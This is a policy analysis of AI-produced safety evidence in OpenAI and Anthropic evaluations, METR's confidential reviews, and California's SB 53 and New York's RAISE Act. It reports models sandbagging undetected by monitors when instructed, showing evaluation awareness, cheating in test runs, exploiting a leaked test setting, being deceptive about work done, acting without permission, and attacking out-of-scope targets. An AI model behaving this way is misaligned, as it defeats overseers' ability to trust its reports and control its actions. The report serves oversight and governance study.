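To test whether the simulation was realistic, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated trajectories (records of what an agent wrote and did) and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This result is reassuring only if Sol is good at spotting simulations.

Astra's own reasoning is less reassuring because it showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to Sol's judgements because the original traffic came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, although this could not rule out unvoiced suspicion.

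OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the shorter launch document, reports that serious flags fell by half but does not mention evaluation awareness alongside that result. The matching paragraph of the revised system card directs readers to this limitation, which a reader of the overview could miss.

### What human checks changed

Human review changed how OpenAI interpreted some of its automated results. To measure how easy Astra is to monitor, the company had GPT-5.6 Sol act as the monitor, answering questions about what Astra had done, and compared its answers with labels from another grader. In a test of whether the model obtained consent before acting, Astra appeared slightly easier to monitor than Sol when reasoning at greater length. But a manual review found that most of the monitor's misses were really disagreements with the grader, for example about which file operation had needed approval.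 OpenAI concluded that the apparent improvement was not meaningful.

The card's section on dots, always-on agents powered by Astra, has simpler examples. In two tests of whether longer working periods made Astra less careful, the grader flagged one sample in each as an attempted violation. Manual review cleared both, but OpenAI does not report reviewing the samples that the grader passed, so this check is one-sided in the same way as the transcript reading in Anthropic's audit.

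Reading transcripts can also expose a faulty test. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some partly trained models worked out that there was only one from a setting whose name included "single_true". The flaw closely resembles the imaginary "scheming_test.py" that Bowkis and colleagues used to illustrate an alien mistake. OpenAI does not report who or what chose the setting's name, so the example is not evidence that AI systems make this mistake more often than people do.

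### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI explains its biology rating fairly clearly. It ran four tests for the High threshold, compared Astra's scores with cut-offs based on expert performance, and treated the model as High because three scores exceeded them. One of the three did so only after an adjustment. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the cut-off of 80%. OpenAI then used probes to identify refusals and counted them as correct, which reclassified 16 answers and raised the score to 90%. The adjustment was cautious, since it made the model look more dangerous, and a reader can see exactly what it changed.

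The alignment argument is much less precise. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and that, when instructed to, it could deliberately underperform in tests without monitors detecting it. In one test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI told each model to underperform and evade detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

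OpenAI still released Astra, explaining that its alignment evaluations "make us confident in still deploying this model". Those evaluations were central to the published justification, so OpenAI relied on AI-produced evidence to the extent that AI systems ran or graded them. AI systems did so in the simulated coding tasks, but OpenAI doesn't identify the grader for several of the other evaluations, including those on deception.

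The final decision drew on an internal Safeguards Report, and the card includes a public summary of it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI does not publish how much weight either gave to particular results.

In OpenAI's own test, Astra never attacked a honeypot, a planted target that it was not supposed to attack. Results were more mixed in an outside test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which simulated difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The Institute's test also depended on AI, because other language models simulated every tool. Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies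 in the simulation, and the Institute could not yet determine how far this affected Astra's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes a Google DeepMind rule under which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The rule lists the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council as examples, joined by "and/or", so it leaves open which body must approve a plan. The rule also concerns the response to an alert, so it does not establish whether an AI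 graded the tests that triggered the alert or whether people checked the grades.

### Safety cases before training continues

A system card published at release comes too late to inform decisions about training. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The documentation would ideally be a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

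In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how people would review a safety case. Once the case is complete, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for gaps in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. Auditors also get enough access to verify the argument, and the leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

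These rules make particular people responsible for the judgement, but AI systems would still produce some of the evidence. 卜 reports that AI agents would find and repair faulty training environments, and that both people and automated systems would review datasets. A human author could also ask an AI to draft the case or the dissent. The three leaders' vetoes would protect less than they appear to if all three relied on the same grader's scores.

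IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports an OpenAI guideline that developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, including any data it generated or work it graded, so that they can remove its influence. A company that could do this would already have much of the information it needs to disclose which model graded which test.

Under the proposal, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI had already adopted a similar rule for its internal monitoring, under which it halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

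In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the full proposal would be "miles ahead of where we are today", though he did not know whether it would be enough. He also discussed OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. Poor test results can therefore stop a release that OpenAI has already planned.

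By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to reach outside customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, but it is unclear when it must. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sealed training environments. This could find weaknesses that people would miss, but failed attempts are good evidence of security only if the models tried their best. The Astra card gives some reason to doubt this, since it reports that the model could hide deliberate underperformance when told to.

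### Disclosure without a common format

OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across its own system cards because its graders, datasets and policies change. Comparing scores between companies is even harder, and the standards now under discussion might not help much with AI-graded evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. They favour basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code.

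Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, as Mowshowitz noted. It could start with something simpler than a common capability scale, such as a form on which each company lists its graders, their versions and how often they agree with people.

For now, a company that publishes an unwelcome measurement may draw criticism that a less open competitor avoids. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) traced the controversy over the model largely to OpenAI's own admission that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Critics could cite the decline only because OpenAI had measured and published it, and no common reporting format requires its competitors to do the same. This single case does not establish that the developer that discloses most is always criticised most.

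## METR's review of an Anthropic risk report: outside readers with confidential access

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR confidential material about Claude Opus 4.6 so that METR could review the company's case that the model posed little risk of sabotage. METR had done one such review before. According to METR (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on the earlier models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

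At the time, Anthropic's policy required a detailed argument about misalignment once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not do this but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). It so wrote the argument anyway and published it on 10 February, after releasing the model.

### What Anthropic claimed and what Claude contributed

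Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible" and based this conclusion on four claims. It argued that its training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and that its tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests, and that the model's limited abilities and the company's safeguards together made ambitious harmful action very difficult. Anthropic then applied these claims to eight ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or the training data of later models.

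Claude produced some of the evidence for these claims. The tests included the automated behavioural audits from the system card, which Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run or score. Anthropic trusted these models mainly because of "dozens of hours of human review of their outputs", but, as in the system card, it did not report how often staff had disagreed with the scores. It also cited an earlier trial of the audit method, in which it had instructed an older Claude model to behave oddly. The method identified the behaviour in seven of ten cases without human help, and one of the three misses was relevant to sabotage.

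A less obvious example is in a footnote about training. Anthropic wanted to show that its reinforcement learning tasks did not reward models for seeking power, but it had no precise definition to check them against. It gave Opus 4.5 extensive information about every training environment, including the full training code, and asked it to score, from 0 to 100, how likely each one was to encourage power-seeking or similarly broad ambitions. The grader failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. Anthropic named the grader and published its main instructions and scoring scale, but readers could not tell how well it had done the task.

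### What METR learned in confidence

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the report's full text, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team. It also asked more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages.

Some of the questions concerned the training scan, and METR initially considered the lack of information about it a significant problem. Anthropic then disclosed that the scan had failed for 4% of environments and that a basic check by staff suggested those environments were no more worrying than the rest. It also shared information about human review and the results of further scans. METR downgraded the problem to a minor one, but still thought Anthropic should ask Opus 4.5 more explicitly about the incentives that the scoring created.

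METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for reviews as important as this one, ideally with people verifying their judgements.

Another answer concerned the published finding that Opus 4.6 had become much better at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that the experiments behind it had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The second reaction matters more for public readers, who have to decide how far to trust the other results.

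### The five redactions

METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company's interests justified the loss of transparency, and whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR broadly accepted these labels, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property.

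METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted material had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

Members of the public cannot read the five passages, so they cannot tell whether one of them contains a result that would undermine the argument. METR read them and publicly judged that they did not conceal any such result, an assurance Anthropic could not provide by itself. Readers still have to trust METR, but it has its own reputation to protect and had shown elsewhere in the review that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic.

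METR's judgement covered only text that Anthropic had written in the report and then removed. METR did not assess whether the report should have included information that Anthropic provided in private correspondence. The 4% failure rate and the problems with the side-task experiments both came from that correspondence. METR mentioned them in its review, so readers learned more than they would have from a simple approval of the redactions.

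Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. It checked the review for sensitive information under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and METR rephrased one minor point about changes in the model's scale and training. METR disclosed this and reported that the change did not affect its major conclusions. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. That weakens a favourable review as evidence, since an unfavourable one might never have appeared. But METR was free throughout to tell people that it was conducting a review, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer's control to redactions.

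### Agreement with the conclusion, doubts about the argument

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of five of the eight routes to catastrophe and mostly agreed about the other three. It also considered the report's information sufficient, meaning that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

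METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the tests. Much of the AI-produced evidence depends on this claim. METR expected that models could recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and it wanted a deeper analysis of how this affected their behaviour.

In its own measurements, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It warned that the difference may not reflect a real change, because it had used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. Still, the cheating suggested to METR that Anthropic's assessment might have missed other faults.

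METR's other main objection concerned Anthropic's evidence for the limits of the model's abilities, which relied heavily on the survey of 16 staff. Five had initially answered that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, or was likely to be able to within three months given better tools. They changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. METR could not tell whether the contact had put pressure on them, because it did not have a detailed account of those conversations.

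METR would have been less confident in agreeing with the conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement does not show that the original argument was strong enough to justify the release.

Anthropic revised the report in response to the criticism. In a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR dropped two significant and six minor issues, and moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing with the claim about training. It remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals. METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March and recommended the first, which assessed the report as METR originally received it. Readers can compare the reviews to see which objections led to changes.

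### A survey result that METR corrected

Anthropic replaced these single-model reports with broader Risk Reports under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report and was less satisfied this time. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone.

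Through its confidential access, METR found further problems with the staff survey. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen it while privately putting the chance at 40%, which would hardly establish a very low risk. METR also learned that one of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question afterwards. It therefore considered it inaccurate to report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and it expected Anthropic to correct this.

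This survey's evidence came from people, but the same kind of error could occur when a company reports that people checked an AI's scores. METR found the error by asking about the individual responses behind the total, but it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure in those conversations, but it could not examine them directly.

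The Risk Report had no specific redactions for METR to assess, yet it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. If a developer leaves material out from the start, no redaction shows that it is missing. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included this evidence.

### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. Anthropic must disclose every redaction and aims to briefly explain each one. Outside review is compulsory only when both the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are significant. Redactions are significant if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess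 whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

When the duty applies, the terms are better than those METR had in February. At least one reviewer sees each section, and Anthropic may remove only what it must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They must keep confidential information secret, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

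Anthropic largely controls whether the duty applies, because it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In June, for example, it judged that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at AI research, so that model would not have triggered a compulsory review. Anthropic's November statement to investors probably would not trigger one either, because it was about the company as a whole and the rule depends on Anthropic's conclusion about a model.

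Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time. The research organisation GovAI welcomed the greater transparency, but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

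Anthropic's policy acknowledges the problem of AI-produced evidence only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes there that once AI can automate AI research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may also be able to manipulate it. It recommends that developers then meet "very high evidentiary standards" and consider carefully whether key evidence is suspect. Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to following these recommendations, and its list of what a Risk Report must contain does not include which evidence an AI produced.

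### From invited readers to embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed third-party evaluators in their companies. METR had a limited form of inside access before then. In March, METR (2026) reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to the relevant systems and information.

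A longer-term presence at Anthropic could reduce METR's dependence on the company's account. For the sabotage review, METR worked mainly from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied, along with public evidence and its own tests. It could ask about inconsistencies it noticed, but it could not be sure that the answers were complete. An embedded evaluator with access to the original records could, for instance, sample transcripts itself and check how often the grader model was wrong. The evaluator would need the right to choose the records, since a developer could unintentionally select an unrepresentative sample.

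An embedded evaluator could also start earlier. METR sent Anthropic a draft of the sabotage review within two weeks, but began only after the model's release. According to METR, its review of the first Risk Report began on 6 March and appeared on 8 May, about nine weeks later. In between, Anthropic unveiled the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Under the July policy, reviewers are asked to comment within 30 days, which would shorten the delay but leave less time for the repeated questioning that uncovered the survey error.

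Outside testing before release has become more common, but testers can assess a model's behaviour without learning how the developer used AI to reach its own conclusions. The pledges would help with that only if evaluators could see the internal analysis while a decision was still open and could publish their disagreement without the developer's permission.

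## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed. State laws are mandatory, but neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act expressly requires a developer to disclose that an AI produced its safety evidence. Several clauses come close, and New York has set up an office that could probably add the requirement.

### Whom SB 53 covers

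SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to summarise safety assessments. Smaller ones have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses.

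Those assessments concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Most of the biology, hacking and sabotage tests in a system card relate to one of these. A test of whether a model flatters its users probably does not, so a developer could hand that test to an AI without SB 53 applying.

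State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill the year before, and legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and moved assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential ones, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers have to explain their methods, but they choose the methods and how much detail to give.

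### What a large developer must publish

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code contains the main duties. Under subdivision (a), a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. Paragraph (a)(4) requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. This description would be a natural place to disclose that an AI reads the transcripts and staff read its summary. But a developer could instead write that senior leaders review every assessment before release, without saying who made the assessment or how much of the evidence the leaders saw.

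Paragraph (a)(10) covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent "oversight mechanisms". A model that grades safety tests is part of the developer's oversight, and it would be circumventing that oversight if it graded dishonestly. A developer that took this paragraph seriously would therefore have to discuss its AI graders in the framework. Readers would learn that the company uses such graders, but not which results in a particular system card depended on them.

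How much the framework reveals depends on how specific it is. A developer that has promised expert checks on a sample of the AI's scores breaks the law if it skips them. Dropping the promise later is probably a material change, which the developer must publish and justify within 30 days. A developer that never mentioned who does the grading can switch from people to AI without changing its framework. The law therefore gives companies some reason to be vague. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the level of detail in these frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

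The transparency report is more specific to each model. Under (c)(2), a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the "other steps" it took to fulfil its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

The duty to summarise an assessment does not seem to cover the use of AI in it, though no court has ruled on this. Summaries always omit something, and the legislature specifically listed the involvement of third parties. Courts often infer from such a list that legislators meant to leave out what they did not mention. Nothing in (c)(2) clearly required OpenAI to identify every grader in the Astra system card, or Anthropic to publish its paragraph about Opus 4.6 debugging its own evaluations. The opposing argument is that a good summary includes the method,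 and the choice of grader can be an important part of the method because it can change the scores.

The "other steps" clause helps only if the framework contains a relevant step. A developer whose framework requires human checks of AI scores would have to summarise those checks for each model. The act also encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices, but does not require them.

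The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer can publish it at release, after deciding to deploy. Neither internal use nor giving a model to an outside group mainly for evaluation counts as deployment. The duty to summarise applies only where there is an assessment, so a developer whose framework calls for no test of a certain risk has nothing to summarise for that risk.

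### Another company's AI as a third-party evaluator

Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro score some transcripts from its tests of Opus 4.6. The act does not define "third-party evaluator," so it is unclear whether a developer could describe such models that way.

The purpose of outside evaluation supports counting a rival's model as an outside evaluator. A rival's model is less likely to share the blind spots of the model under test, and its maker has no commercial reason to make a competitor look safe. But the developer's own staff would still write the grader's instructions, choose the transcripts and see the scores first, and they could discard the results and try another model. METR, by contrast, questioned Anthropic and published its disagreements.

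The act's wording also suggests that a third party is a person or organisation. Its definition of deployment uses "third party" for someone who receives a model to use, modify or copy it. The better reading is that a rival's AI is a tool when the developer runs it, and that the rival becomes a third-party evaluator only if its staff do the evaluating. A developer that listed GPT-5.1 as an outside evaluator without explaining that it ran the model itself would risk misleading readers.

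An outside organisation counts as a third party even if AI does most of its work. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, for example, language models simulated every tool in the exercise. A developer can accurately report the Institute's involvement and still lead readers to think people did more of the testing than they did.

### Confidential reports on internal use

Subdivision (d) requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

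These summaries may be the only official account of a powerful unreleased model, and AI may have produced much of the evidence behind them. A developer that monitors internal use as Anthropic does, with software reviewing nearly everything, could tell the Office that it had found no serious misbehaviour without saying how little of the material people had read.

A developer could also decide that automated monitoring, which produces a continuous stream of scores, is not an assessment, and summarise only the final memo by its staff. The Office would have trouble noticing this. The act requires it to review reports of safety incidents but not the internal-use summaries, and gives it no express power to demand the full assessments.

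Developers must separately report a "critical safety incident." The term includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A grader model that deliberately hid another model's sabotage might qualify, and the developer would then have to tell the Office within 15 days of discovering it. An ordinary grading error would not qualify, even if it led to the release of a dangerous model.

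### "Our safety team assessed the model"

Subdivision (e) is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty to disclose AI's role. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and it bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban also covers the confidential summaries, because it is not limited to published documents.

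Suppose a large developer writes in a transparency report, "Our safety team assessed the model." In fact, an AI system designed the tests for catastrophic risk, ran them, graded the transcripts and concluded that the model was safe. Staff read its two-page summary and approved it.

Most readers would take the sentence to mean that people had examined the evidence and reached a judgement. They would expect those people to have noticed a badly designed test or a strange transcript, but nobody could have noticed either from the summary. The error also concerns the management of risk, since human review is one of the main protections against a faulty AI evaluation. SB 53 does not define "materially", but in securities cases US courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably have considered a fact important. A regulator deciding how far to trust a safety finding would probably consider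 this fact important.

The developer would have a reasonable defence. People routinely take credit for work they do with software, and nobody thinks an accountant lied about preparing accounts because a program did the sums. The safety team chose the AI system, approved its conclusion and remains responsible for it. Developers have also written openly about automated testing, so an informed reader might expect it. If the finding was correct, the developer could argue that the sentence misled nobody about the actual risk.

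The comparison with accounting software is weak, because the rules of addition leave little room for judgement, while this AI system made nearly all the judgements. The sentence does seem misleading, but proving it *materially* misleading would be harder and would probably depend on whether the developer had relied on the AI's conclusion. If people had separately run enough tests to justify the release, the AI's role might not matter much. If the AI's work was the only good evidence, the sentence concealed the main weakness in the safety argument.

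Even then, the ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made "in good faith" if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". An employee who sincerely believed that reading the summary amounted to an assessment might meet the good-faith condition. To decide whether the statement was reasonable, a court could look at how other companies describe similar work. The phrase "our team assessed the model" looks more reasonable if they all use it, and less reasonable if several begin to identify their AI graders. An internal email warning that nobody had read the transcripts would weaken the developer's claim to both good faith and reasonableness.

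If only an AI read the transcripts, "Our safety team read the transcripts" would be plainly false. "We assessed the model" would be much easier to defend, since "we" can refer to a company and everything it uses. A cautious lawyer could therefore solve the problem by making the sentence vaguer, without telling readers anything more. The ban on misleading statements does little about developers who don't mention the AI's role.

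The developer would also be difficult to catch, because SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text fits this description better than that of Ziosi and colleagues, who call the act a "trust but verify" approach that gives government the power to check companies' claims. They also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

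Whistleblowers could matter because safety staff are the people most likely to know who read the transcripts. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law and report it to the Attorney General. It does not protect contractors. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the "large" category. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller ones too.

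### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it much closer to SB 53, and the two laws now use the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

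The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, whereas California requires only a description of its approach. This difference could be useful, because a bare statement that leaders review each assessment would be harder to defend in New York. Both laws have the same ban on misleading statements and the same good-faith exception, so the sentence about the safety team raises the same arguments in both states. New York allows higher penalties, up to $3 million for repeat violations, but its act lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

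The larger difference is who administers the law. New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services. The office receives the confidential summaries of internal-use assessments and must agree before a developer can depart from the three-month schedule. Unlike California's law, New York's expressly allows the office to share the summaries with other government bodies. The office must also consider sending them to the Attorney General.

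By late 2026, New York was preparing to use these powers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that the state had opened a registration portal and launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Its researchers could ask technical questions about graders and human checks that an ordinary legal review might miss. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

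### How New York could add the missing requirement

SB 53 gives no California agency a general power to write new reporting rules. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to some of its definitions. California would therefore probably need a new law to require disclosure of AI-produced evidence.

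DIGIT might be able to require such disclosure by regulation. Under section 1429, the office can adopt rules to implement the act and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. A rule could require a developer to disclose, for every assessment in its transparency report, whether an AI wrote the tests, graded them or drew the conclusion, and what people had checked.

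Morrison Foerster reads the section as allowing DIGIT to impose new requirements. That seems the more natural reading, though no court has to accept it. The section's list of examples is expressly open-ended, and DIGIT would not need a law's permission merely to think about new requirements. A developer that opposed the rule could argue that "may consider" is weaker than "may impose", and that the examples are fairly modest, such as providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office.

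The office also has quicker options. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's guidance already sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. DIGIT designs the system through which companies submit them, so it could add a question about which findings an AI produced. It could also state in guidance that a framework that omits the role of AI does not describe the review of assessments "in detail." Neither step would bind companies as firmly as a regulation, but a developer that left the question blank would at least draw attention to the omission.

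Regulation has some advantages over a statute here. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The same concern applies to a disclosure rule, since a list of AI's roles that made sense in 2026 could be out of date a year later. An office can revise a form more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Readers in California could also see any answer that a developer published for New York.

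A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would go further, requiring quarterly reports on AI-run research, annual outside safety audits and a senior officer's certification of filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The reports on AI-run research would come close to the missing duty, but a company could disclose that AI does 30% of its research without identifying which safety tests that share included. The certification might do more, because an officer who has to vouch personally for the sentence "our safety team assessed the model" has a good reason to ask who did the assessment.

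### State audits and federal pre-emption

Other state measures focus on outside checks. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent safety compliance audits to duties similar to California's. Two California bills from 2025 also proposed outside checks. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Wiener told a conference in February, when discussing the provisions missing from SB 53, that he expects audit requirements to return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

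Federal law could still override these state requirements, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it does. By late November, the Trump administration's attempts to displace state AI laws consisted of an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. However, the executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

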